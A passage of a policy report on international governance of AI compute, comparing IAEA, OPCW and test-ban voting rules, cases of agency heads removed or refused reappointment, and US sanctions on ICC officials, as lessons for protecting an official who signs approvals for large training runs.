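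Time's *The Three Horses* reported that few neutral countries supported the three-head plan. Hammarskjöld died in an air crash in September 1961. Within weeks the Soviet Union proposed a single temporary head who would work with three deputies, none with a veto, according to Papers Past's *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*. The Soviet retreat is weak evidence that Moscow had come to believe in neutral officials. Moscow still had a veto in the Security Council, including over the choice of the next Secretary-General, so it could give way on the secretariat at little risk.

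### How the IAEA's Statute divides authority

The IAEA has much the structure the Americans suggested, with one official in charge of the staff and a board of states above that official. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report any violation they find to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply. If so, it calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

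The Director General has no power under this article to hold back a report or declare a state guilty. The agency has reported Iran and North Korea, among others, to the Security Council. If a state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. The Security Council or individual governments decide on broader measures, such as economic sanctions.

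Most decisions of the IAEA Board need only a majority of the members present and voting. That is 18 votes if all 35 members vote, and 13 if only the required minimum of 24 attend and all of them vote. No state has a veto, and nothing in the IAEA Statute prevents a Board member from voting on its own case. The most technically advanced states have an advantage in getting seats. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state of any region not already included, and the General Conference elects the other 22. On an AI board chosen this way, the countries with the largest training runs would almost always have seats.

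The Statute also gives the agency a role much closer to a keyholder's. Its drafters expected states to supply the agency with nuclear material, which it would store and hand out for approved projects. It would have to guard the material against forcible seizure and avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country. A state that wanted some would explain its project, and the agency could send experts to examine it. The staff would guard the material, but the Board, not the Director General, would decide whether to approve the project and how the material was used. Suppliers mostly chose to deal directly with buyers, so the agency never became the main store of the world's nuclear fuel.

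### The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar structure. NACWC's *Technical Secretariat*, a page by India's authority for the convention, describes the staff's role as carrying out inspections and assisting the two bodies of member states. The staff can still reach conclusions that a government strongly dislikes. In 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the secretariat had never before formally accused a member of using them. The finding then went to the Executive Council of 41 states. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but that Russia's support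 for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council.

The staff's role in judging violations is smaller under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force. The treaty text, published by the CTBTO, the organization preparing for its entry into force, places an International Data Centre inside the secretariat. The center collects and analyzes signals from monitoring stations, but governments make the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) explains that any member could request an on-site inspection, and the Director-General would choose the inspection team.

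| Body | Who gathers facts | Who judges | Who can act | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors, reporting through the Director General | Board of 35 states | The Board can end assistance; the Security Council can impose sanctions | Board: a majority of those voting. Security Council: 9 of 15, with no veto |
| OPCW | Technical Secretariat | Executive Council of 41 states | The Conference can restrict a member's rights; the Security Council can impose sanctions | Executive Council: 28 of 41. Conference: two thirds of those voting if consensus fails. Security Council: as above |
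| Test-ban organization | Monitoring stations, data center and inspectors | Individual governments and an Executive Council of 51 states | The Conference could restrict a member's rights; the Security Council could impose sanctions | Executive Council: 30 of 51 to approve an inspection, 34 for most other important decisions. Others: as for the OPCW |

The two newer treaties have opposite voting rules for inspections that one member requests of another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to stop it. The test-ban treaty requires 30 of 51 council members to vote for the inspection, so 22 members could block it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

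### One training run under each set of rules

Suppose a company asks for approval of a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a size that Scher and colleagues would allow only with permission. The staff find that the company has misdescribed its training data and recommend refusal. The company's government wants the run to go ahead. The chips will not run the job without a signature made with the Director General's key, and a council of states has the final say.

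If the council followed the IAEA's rules, the government could first delay the staff's report by disputing what information the company had to provide. The Board sets its own meeting dates, so the government's allies could try to postpone the discussion. The government could also take a dispute over the meaning of the rules to the International Court of Justice. None of these steps would start the run, because the chips would still need a signature.

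The government could reverse the staff's recommendation by winning a majority on the Board. It would need at most 18 of the 35 members' votes, including its own if it had a seat. A Director General who then refused to sign would be defying the Board, which controls the office.

Under the OPCW's usual rule, the government would need 28 of the council's 41 votes if the treaty required the council to approve each run, but only 14 members withholding support if the treaty required a vote to refuse one. The convention's inspection rule would favor the staff much more, because their refusal would stand unless 31 members voted to overturn it. Eleven members could therefore protect the refusal by withholding their votes.

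Under the test-ban rule for inspections, the training run would need 30 of 51 votes, so 22 members could stop it. But if the staff supplied only data, members would have no recommendation to reverse. Each government would have to decide what the training code and test results meant, and governments without their own specialists might follow an ally's interpretation. The company's government could then ignore the staff's view without openly challenging it.

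Any one of the three heads Khrushchev proposed could uphold this refusal, or stop a run that the staff considered safe. Scher and colleagues defend their two-country council by arguing that an agreement is more responsive and flexible when few parties have to agree to change it.

If the council upheld the refusal, the government could try to ignore it by using older chips or disabling the locks. The inspectors could report this, but a permanent member of the Security Council could veto any punishment there. The government could also leave the organization. The IAEA Statute now lets a member withdraw by written notice, with no waiting period. Leaving would be less attractive than it is for a state with its own uranium plants, because the locked chips would still need the keyholder's signature afterward.

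### For and against leaving the decision to states

The main argument for separating the staff's findings from the final decision is that governments might not accept a treaty otherwise. A state may let foreign inspectors into its laboratories if their report does not automatically lead to punishment. Governments would also bear the consequences of a refusal, including retaliation by the country whose computing had stopped. Enforcement would depend on them, as Wasil notes it does at the IAEA and the OPCW. A board can also overrule engineers who misread a training plan and would halt a harmless project, or a corrupt official who would approve a dangerous one.

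The separation has a serious disadvantage for authorization. If a majority of states can order the Director General to sign, the staff hold the key but don't decide how it is used. A government that wants a signature then has little reason to bribe or threaten them, because it can seek votes on the board instead. Staff who expect the board to overrule them may also soften their advice. When the states cannot agree, as in the Congo, the staff may have to make the political decision themselves, without clear instructions or much protection from the governments that dislike the result.

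A treaty could give the staff more power by letting their decision stand unless a large majority of states overturned it. It could also have the chips require both a staff signature and signatures from several states, so that the board could block a run but could not approve one over the staff's refusal. This would still protect a refusal only as long as the official who made it stayed in office. Under rules like the IAEA's, where the Board appoints the Director General every four years with the General Conference's approval, a board that wanted a different answer could choose someone more willing to sign.

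## Case histories of agency heads removed or refused another term

Member states have replaced the heads of international organizations by dismissing them or refusing them another term, and in one case they have left the posts empty. Whoever took over a compute custodian's office would normally take over the authorization key too.

### José Bustani's dismissal from the OPCW

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states unanimously gave him a second and final term, due to run until May 2005. The United States supported him then, but less than two years later it led the campaign to remove him.

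According to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), American officials quietly asked Brazil in late January 2002 to arrange Director-General Bustani's departure. They then asked Bustani to resign, and he refused. On 21 March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it short of the 28 votes needed. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, which voted 48 to 7 on 22 April, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss Bustani immediately. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no procedure for removing a Director-General, so the Conference used its normal voting rule for matters of substance.

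The Council and the Conference both require a two-thirds majority, but abstentions count against a motion only in the Council, as Stanič (2004) notes in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*. The 48 votes for dismissal were 87% of those cast but came from only a third of the 145 member states. Dismissal would have taken 97 votes under the Council's rule. The failed Council motion would have passed with 77% if the Conference's rule had applied. If 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against dismissal in the Conference, the motion would have failed.

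Money probably influenced the vote. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and the Associated Press reported in 2005 that the American delegation had suggested it would withhold its dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* recalled a warning that Japan and others would do the same. Bustani told the Conference that the American contribution for the year was 12 million euros and that half had already been paid. He asked in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002) whether six million euros was too high a price for the organization's independence.

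The American case against Bustani was about his management. In Mahley (2002), *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the US representative accused him of poor financial control, arbitrary staffing decisions and disdain for the Executive Council. The agency did expect to complete only 55% of its planned inspections that year, which Bustani blamed on underfunding by the member states. He said the auditor had approved the 2001 accounts and his critics had rejected his offer of an independent inquiry.

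Bustani believed the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was accusing Iraq of having chemical weapons. John Bolton, the American official who ran the campaign against him, called this irrelevant and said Bustani was incompetent. But Avis Bohlen, one of Bolton's deputies, told the Associated Press that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide Bustani "had to go". There was no inquiry, so member states had to vote on the management charges without an independent finding on whether they were true. A government that disliked a keyholder's refusals could likewise justify a removal by pointing to late accounts or unhappy staff, and those complaints might be partly true.

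Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The OPCW argued that a Director-General was not a staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected both arguments. The judges found the Conference's reasons "extremely vague" and objected that Bustani had no chance to defend himself before an independent body. They wrote that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if member states could end appointments whenever they liked. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing.

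The tribunal annulled the dismissal and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros in moral damages. It did not reinstate him, and he had not asked it to. His deputy had taken over at once. *New OPCW Head Appointed* (Gordon, 2002) reports that the members chose a successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, on 25 July 2002. Pfirter had run the agency for about a year by the time of the judgment. A court that could suspend a dismissal until it had heard the case would protect a keyholder much better than damages awarded afterward.

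### Two leaders refused another term

Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat, was the UN's Secretary-General from 1992 to 1996. The General Assembly could reappoint him only if the Security Council recommended him. On 19 November 1996, 14 Council members voted for him, but the United States vetoed the recommendation. The United Nations' *Security Council in 1996 Recommends Kofi Annan as Secretary-General* (1997) records that the veto ended his attempt at a second term.

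American officials said publicly that Boutros-Ghali had resisted cutting the UN's costs and bureaucracy. Their ambassador, Madeleine Albright, told the Council that he had lost the confidence of Congress, according to the Deseret News' *U.S. vetoes a second term for U.N. secretary general* (1996). Congress controlled the money the United States owed the UN. Boutros-Ghali thought the United States opposed him because he had been too independent. A chronology by the Global Policy Forum, which is sympathetic to him, adds that Republicans were attacking him during President Clinton's reelection campaign. A UN report on Israel's shelling of a UN post in Lebanon also angered Washington, but it came out in May, after the administration had decided to oppose him.

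The other fourteen members had voted for Boutros-Ghali and still wanted him after the veto, and African governments at first refused to nominate anyone else. The United States warned them that it would consider candidates from other continents, in which case Africa would lose its turn in the post. At the end of November the chairman of the Organization of African Unity invited other nominations, and Boutros-Ghali suspended his candidacy. France alone then opposed Kofi Annan, the UN's head of peacekeeping, until it gave way on 13 December, 24 days after the veto.

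Robert Watson lost the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, in an ordinary election. He had spoken bluntly about the dangers of fossil fuels. According to CBS News, the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a February 2001 memo, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" The following year the United States declined to renominate Watson, an American resident, and backed Rajendra Pachauri of India. Pachauri won a secret ballot on 19 April 2002, three days before Bustani's dismissal, with 76 votes to Watson's 49. A third candidate received seven, according to Fowler, in *U.S. scientist voted off international climate panel*.

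The memo shows that ExxonMobil wanted Watson out, but not that its request decided the vote. The United States denied bowing to pressure, and Dickson (2002) reported that many developing countries wanted one of their own experts as chair. The United States also rejected a compromise under which the two men would have shared the chair. Britain had supported Watson but accepted the result.

Watson's removal did not make the panel's science milder. Its next major report, published under Pachauri in 2007, called climate warming "unequivocal". Hundreds of scientists write and review these reports, so replacing the chair changes relatively little. By contrast, if one official's signature decided whether chips ran, a new official could reverse the policy on their first day.

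### The trade court that ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an appeals court, the Appellate Body, with seven seats. Three judges hear each case. Judges serve four-year terms, renewable once, and the member states appoint them by consensus, so any one of more than 160 governments can block an appointment.

In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and publicly cited rulings that it thought went beyond the questions under appeal. From 2017 it blocked every new appointment. It complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated earlier rulings as binding, created obligations governments had never accepted, and kept working on cases after their terms ended. Some other WTO members shared parts of this criticism but wanted to fill the seats while they negotiated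 reforms.

The number of judges fell as their terms expired. In December 2019 only one remained, too few to hear a new appeal, and that judge's term ended in November 2020. The United States did not have to dismiss any judges or persuade any other country. A government that loses a trade case can now appeal to a court with no judges, which stops the ruling from taking effect. The European Union and a group of other members set up a substitute arbitration system in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join.

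A state could use the same tactic against a compute custodian by blocking the appointment of a keyholder. This would either shut down everyone's computing or free it from control, depending on what happens by default when an authorization expires.

### Why Mohamed ElBaradei kept his post

The United States failed to remove Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat who had led the IAEA since 1997. Its stated objection in 2005 was that nobody should head a UN agency for more than two terms. But it had also clashed with him over Iraq, where he reported before the 2003 invasion that inspectors had found no revived nuclear weapons program, and over Iran, which some Western officials thought he treated too gently. Pomper's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* recounts a *Washington Post* report that the Bush administration was searching dozens of intercepted calls between him and Iranian diplomats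 for something to use against him.

ElBaradei needed two thirds of the 35-member Board, or 24 votes, so the United States could have blocked him with 11 allies. The rules made him easier to remove than Bustani, whose opponents needed a two-thirds majority. The United States also paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, slightly more than its share at the OPCW. Neither the voting rule nor financial dependence therefore explains why Bustani was removed and ElBaradei was not.

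The difference was mostly political. France, Germany and many developing countries supported ElBaradei, and European governments shared his preference for negotiating with Iran. His finding on Iraq had proved correct. The argument for a two-term limit was weak because his two predecessors had served 20 and 16 years. The United States also needed a candidate to replace him. Australia's foreign minister ruled himself out, two Japanese diplomats apparently declined, and nobody had come forward by the end-of-2004 deadline. Potential rivals wanted to be sure of support before declaring, but governments would back only declared candidates.

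RFE/RL's *IAEA Head Appointed To Third Term* (2005) reports that no other Board member backed the United States in opposing a third term for ElBaradei. The United States dropped its opposition after Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice met him on 9 June 2005. Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* reports that the Board approved him by consensus four days later.

ElBaradei may have made a concession to win reappointment. Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* quoted a Western diplomat as saying that the United States had backed him "in exchange for what it hopes will be a tougher stance on Iran". ElBaradei said that Washington had simply joined an overwhelming majority. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of a bargain, but a keyholder who survived a challenge could have agreed to something in private, and the vote would look the same either way.

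### The 2026 contest for Secretary-General

António Guterres's second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council held its first straw poll on his successor on 30 July, with seven candidates. In these secret ballots, each member encourages or discourages each candidate, or expresses no opinion. The permanent members used red ballots from the sixth poll, on 16 October, which showed how many potential vetoes each candidate faced but not who had cast them.

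Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the straw polls throughout the autumn but did not overcome the permanent members' opposition. In the ninth poll, on 20 November, each of the eight candidates received "discourage" votes from at least two permanent members, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026). Massoud (2026) reports in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* that the American ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside".

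The tenth poll, on 30 November, did not settle the matter. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the leaked results for the four leading candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
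| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan's 11 votes of 15 would have met the two-thirds rule that the IAEA Board applies to its Director General, but under the Council's rule either of the two permanent members opposing her could block her. Council members had still not reached agreement as of 4 December. The American ambassador spoke of contingency plans, and some diplomats thought a UN under-secretary-general might act as caretaker in January. A discouraging vote in a straw poll is not a veto, and such opposition can disappear overnight, as France's did in 1996.

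Grossi's candidacy is the most relevant to a keyholder because he has led the IAEA since 2019 and kept the post while campaigning. He was still addressing reporters as Director General two days before the ninth poll. He has a conflict of interest, whether or not he acted on it, because any of the five permanent members could veto his promotion and all five sit on the Board that receives his reports. In June 2025, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused him of helping to bring about the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites through a biased report. Iran was defending itself against that report's findings, so the accusation is weak evidence of bias. Three of the permanent members discouraged Grossi in the tenth poll, but the ballots are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether his work at the IAEA was the reason.

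A compute keyholder who hoped for a higher international post would have the same incentive to avoid offending the states that could grant or refuse it. A treaty could bar former keyholders from such posts for some years, though this might deter good candidates.

### Dismissal, non-renewal and vacancy compared

| Case | When states could act | Support needed to remove or block | What happened to the post |
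|---|---|---|---|
| Bustani, 2002 | At any time | Two thirds of votes cast | The deputy took over, then a new head after three months |
| Boutros-Ghali, 1996 | At the end of a term | One permanent member | A successor took over when the term ended |
| Watson, 2002 | At the end of a term | More votes than he received, for a rival | The rival took over |
| WTO judges, 2016–2020 | At the end of each term | One member state | The seats stayed empty |
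| ElBaradei, 2005 | At the end of a term | 12 of 35 Board members | He stayed |

Of the methods used in these cases, dismissal needed the widest support and was the only one that a tribunal later condemned. It is also the fastest, so it would tempt a government that wanted one particular signature. The draft agreement between the United States and China would explicitly let its Council recall the Director-General at any time.

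Non-renewal usually needs fewer votes than removal, and governments need not give a reason. The ILO judges relied on Bustani's right to finish his term, and someone whose term has ended cannot use that argument. Governments also know years ahead when a term will end, so they can wait for that date.

A vacancy is the most damaging outcome for an organization that has to keep making decisions, and blocked appointments can cause one even if every serving official is fully independent. Compensating officials does not fill a vacancy, and it can be slow even in ordinary disputes. The WTO's Director-General ended the contracts of two deputy heads shortly after taking office in March 2021. *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute* (Kanth, 2026) describes an order to compensate them almost five years later.

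### Officials who gave way quietly

Bustani told the Conference in 2002 that no head of an international organization had ever been dismissed during a term. If he was right, member states either respected these officials' independence or rarely needed to dismiss them, because most officials gave in before it came to that. The absence of dismissals is consistent with both explanations. Newspapers and tribunals record the disputes in which an official refused to cooperate and the government persisted.

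Two of the known disputes could have ended quietly. Bolton offered Bustani a "gracious and dignified exit" if he resigned. The Clinton administration reportedly offered Boutros-Ghali an extra year in office, and later a foundation in Geneva with the title of Secretary-General Emeritus. If either man had accepted, the record might show only a voluntary departure.

On 5 April 2002, Bustani wrote to foreign ministers that he would give the largest contributors no special treatment. The same day, according to Mahley, he privately offered to let the United States choose an American as his deputy if it dropped the special session. The United States had an interest in embarrassing him, but Mahley quoted from the document containing the offer. The offer became public only because Washington rejected it. Bustani was willing to risk dismissal, but he was also ready to trade a senior post to avoid it.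 A keyholder facing removal might similarly offer to sign a compute authorization.

The United States led the opposition in all five cases in the table above. That partly reflects its power and its share of the agencies' budgets, but American pressure is also easier to document. Former officials talk to reporters, and campaigners can obtain government documents, as they did with the ExxonMobil memo. These cases are therefore poor evidence that other powerful states would not interfere with a keyholder.

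### A single long term

The usual remedy is to give the head of an organization one long, non-renewable term. The former UN officials Erskine Childers and Brian Urquhart proposed a single seven-year term for the Secretary-General in a study they revised during the dispute over Boutros-Ghali. Albright replied that the United States opposed any change to the selection method, according to the Global Policy Forum.

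Limiting the Director-General to a single term would remove the incentive, present in the draft US-China agreement, to please both governments before renewal. A single-term limit would also have spared the UN the 1996 fight over reappointing its Secretary-General. But it would not have protected Bustani, who was already in his last permitted term when the United States turned against him. With reappointment ruled out, a government that wants an official gone early has to seek dismissal or apply personal pressure.

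The term therefore also needs protection against dismissal. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, for serious misconduct or because they can no longer do the job. A treaty could give a compute keyholder the same protection and let the keyholder continue signing until the judges ruled. But an incompetent keyholder who had committed no misconduct might stay for years, and a corrupt one could sign dangerous approvals during the trial. The treaty could reduce that risk by letting the judges suspend the keyholder and pass the key to a deputy named in the treaty.

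Longer terms also give governments more reason to block anyone who might defy them, because they cannot correct a mistake for seven or eight years. They may settle on a candidate whom none of them expects to be difficult. If they cannot agree, the post falls vacant. Letting the old keyholder stay until a successor arrives would keep authorizations going, but a state able to block every replacement could then keep a keyholder it preferred in office. Having several keyholders with staggered terms would make one vacancy less serious. Under a 4-of-5 rule, computing could continue with one empty seat, although each of the other four keyholders would then have a veto.

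## Case histories of sanctions and pressure on individual officials

A government that cannot remove an official can still target that person's bank account, travel and family. The best-documented target of such pressure is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its 125 member states elect the judges and the prosecutor. The judges' work resembles a keyholder's in that a panel of three grants or refuses each arrest warrant the prosecutor requests. Judges serve a single nine-year term, so governments cannot punish them by blocking their re-election.

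### American sanctions from 2020 to 2026

The United States never joined the International Criminal Court. President Trump signed the first sanctions order against it in June 2020, three months after its appeals judges authorized an investigation of the war in Afghanistan that covered American soldiers and intelligence officers. In September his administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda of Gambia, and Phakiso Mochochoko of Lesotho, who headed a division of her office. President Biden revoked the order in April 2021, though his administration still denied that the court had jurisdiction over Americans.

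In February 2025, Trump issued a new order, published in the Federal Register as *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025). In it, he said the court had taken illegitimate action against the United States and Israel. The court had already issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

| Date | Listed | Stated ground | Court officials under sanctions |
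|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Bensouda and Mochochoko | Investigating Americans in Afghanistan | 2 |
| April 2021 | Nobody; Biden revoked the order | | 0 |
| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan (UK) | Actions against the United States and Israel | 1 |
| June 2025 | Judges Bossa (Uganda), Ibáñez Carranza (Peru), Alapini-Gansou (Benin) and Hohler (Slovenia) | Rulings on Afghanistan or the Israeli warrants | 5 |
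| August 2025 | Judges Prost (Canada) and Guillou (France); deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan (Fiji) and Niang (Senegal) | Pursuing Americans or Israelis without their governments' consent | 9 |
| December 2025 | Judges Lordkipanidze (Georgia) and Damdin (Mongolia) | Proceedings against Israeli officials | 11 |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Judge Akane (Japan), and trial lawyer Seye (Senegal) | Pursuing officials whose governments had not consented | 13 |
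| October 2026 | The court itself | Claiming jurisdiction over the United States and Israel | 13, plus the court |

The later rounds of sanctions came after individual votes and reached lower-ranking staff. AP's *Rubio hits 2 more International Criminal Court judges with sanctions* (2025) covers the listing of Lordkipanidze and Damdin, three days after both voted to reject an Israeli appeal. Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026) describes the listing of Abdoulaye Seye, who is an employee of the prosecutor's office, not an elected official. His counterpart at a compute custodian might be the engineer who reviews training plans.

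The court's August statement, *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations* (2026), lists 13 people under sanctions: nine of its 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and one staff member. The United States also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert, and three Palestinian rights groups that had supported the court's investigation, under the 2025 order. Scottish Legal News' *US sanctions ICC in bid to cripple international court* gives a total of 17, which may include these four.

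In July 2026 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to take the International Criminal Court apart "brick by brick", according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). Only the member states can dissolve the court, so the campaign also targeted them. An American official quoted in The Irish Times' *Marco Rubio starts campaign to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026) said that countries relying on American aid would face more scrutiny if they continued to support the court, and mentioned sanctions and visa revocations as possible punishments.

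### The argument over consent

The United States argues that a treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) notes that the United States is not a party to the International Criminal Court's founding treaty and has never accepted the court's jurisdiction over American personnel. The administration makes the same argument for Israel.

The court replies that its jurisdiction also depends on where a crime took place. Afghanistan and Palestine are members, so the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed there, whatever the suspect's nationality. Any country can try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil without asking the foreigner's government, and the court's members have in effect delegated that power to it. American critics answer that a government can negotiate with another government over a prisoner, but not with an independent prosecutor.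 The European Union says the court steps in only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to act, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026).

A compute treaty would avoid part of this dispute, because a state that ratified it would have consented to the keyholder's authority. But the dispute would return if a company from a non-member state ran a data center in a member state or bought locked chips from one. The non-member state could then object, as Washington does now, that a foreign official was ruling on its nationals without its consent.

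### How a listing reaches banks and software companies

Under the 2025 order, when the State Department decides that a foreigner has helped the court investigate or prosecute a protected person, the Treasury adds the foreigner's name to its sanctions list. Anyone in the United States who holds that foreigner's property must then freeze it. American citizens and companies may no longer provide the sanctioned person with money, goods or services, including loans and email accounts. The Treasury's rules, summarized by RegAlert (2025), allow exceptions such as legal services and emergency medical care. Willful violations are crimes.

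The travel ban covers more people than the list does. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*, it applies to the court's officials, employees and agents, and to their immediate families, unless the Secretary of State makes an exception.

Foreign companies come under pressure in another way. Barnes & Thornburg's *New administration establishes International Criminal Court related sanctions* explains that the United States can also list a foreigner who gives material support to someone already on the list. A Dutch bank that keeps a judge's account therefore runs some risk of being listed itself. The bank earns very little from one judge, and losing access to dollar payments could ruin it. Closing the account is the safe choice, even if Washington has never contacted the bank and the bank's lawyers think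 the law allows the account to stay open.

Immunity from prosecution is no defense against this. A company that drops a customer is not prosecuting anyone.

### What happened to the officials and their work

The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. Judge Nicolas Guillou told *Le Monde* that November that American companies had closed his accounts, and that the travel site Expedia had canceled his hotel booking in France a few hours after he made it.

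Judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards, and electronic books she had bought disappeared from her device. She also found it very difficult to exchange currencies and send money to relatives. In remarks quoted in *Executive Order 14203*, an online encyclopedia entry, she called these "small annoyances" that become paralyzing when they all happen together. Sanctioned officials have an interest in stressing their hardship, but their accounts are specific and, given the incentives of banks and software companies, plausible.

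The sanctions also hindered the court's work. According to the same Associated Press report, six senior officials had left over concerns about sanctions, American employees feared arrest if they went home, and some human rights groups had stopped cooperating with the court. The American lawyer leading the investigation in Sudan, which had nothing to do with Israel or the United States, sued his own government for protection. The member states moved their 2026 assembly, planned for UN headquarters in New York, to The Hague. ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) cites the sanctions on elected officials and visa restrictions on some delegates as reasons.

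Sanctions on the court itself could do far more damage. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that they cut it off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies. The Treasury issued four licenses to soften the first months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One lets others maintain their dealings with the court for 180 days, until 7 April 2027; the rest cover information technology, pensions and detainees. *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) notes that Washington presents the 180 days as time for the member states to address American concerns, so the license also works as a deadline for concessions.

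Ryan Goodman, a law professor quoted by Scottish Legal News, thought the sanctions could stop trials and force the court to release detainees. The former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte is among those awaiting trial. If chips keep running when their authorization expires, crippling a compute custodian would similarly allow the work it was meant to restrain to go ahead.

### Attempts to protect the court

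The International Criminal Court prepared for sanctions by paying salaries in advance, reportedly for the rest of 2025. It also decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. Three of the judges are suing in the United States to overturn their listings and the order under which they were listed, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

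European governments have not used a stronger tool, the EU's blocking statute. This 1996 law forbids European companies to obey foreign sanctions that the EU has listed, and lets companies harmed by those sanctions claim damages. Duval (2026) explains in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* that the European Commission could add the sanctions on the court to the list without a vote in favor by the member governments or the European Parliament. Reboul (2026) argues in *The Clock Is Ticking* that it should do so before the American license expires.

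The statute has a poor record. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. Duval expects better results for the court, since a caterer or an electricity company in The Hague has little business in the United States to lose. That is a reasonable argument for local suppliers, but the court also needs banks and software suppliers, which have much more to lose. The statute also cannot force an American company to serve anyone.

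Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister has called the EU's blocking statute the "nuclear option". On 4 December 2026 the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say whether the Commission would use it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He pointed instead to a recent notice meant to help European companies keep serving the International Criminal Court. A host government that a compute custodian relied on for protection might also weigh its trade with the sanctioning country.

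### Whether the court gave way

In public, the judges have mostly held firm. In July 2025, after the United States had added four of their colleagues to its sanctions list, they refused to withdraw the warrants for Israeli leaders. They rejected another Israeli appeal that December. When the United States sanctioned the whole court, the ICC replied that it "will not be deterred". The member states responded by setting up a contact group of up to 11 governments to seek relief from the sanctions. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* that the states did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders.

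The Afghanistan case is less clear. The United States canceled Prosecutor Bensouda's visa in April 2019, while judges were considering her request to open the investigation. A week later they refused it, partly because they expected too little cooperation from the governments concerned. The appeals judges reversed that decision in March 2020. In September 2021 her successor, Khan, set aside the part of the investigation that concerned American forces. He said that his resources were limited and that the crimes of the Taliban and the Islamic State were worse. Khan was not under sanctions, which Biden had lifted five months earlier. His stated reasons may have been his real ones, or he may have wanted to avoid new sanctions.

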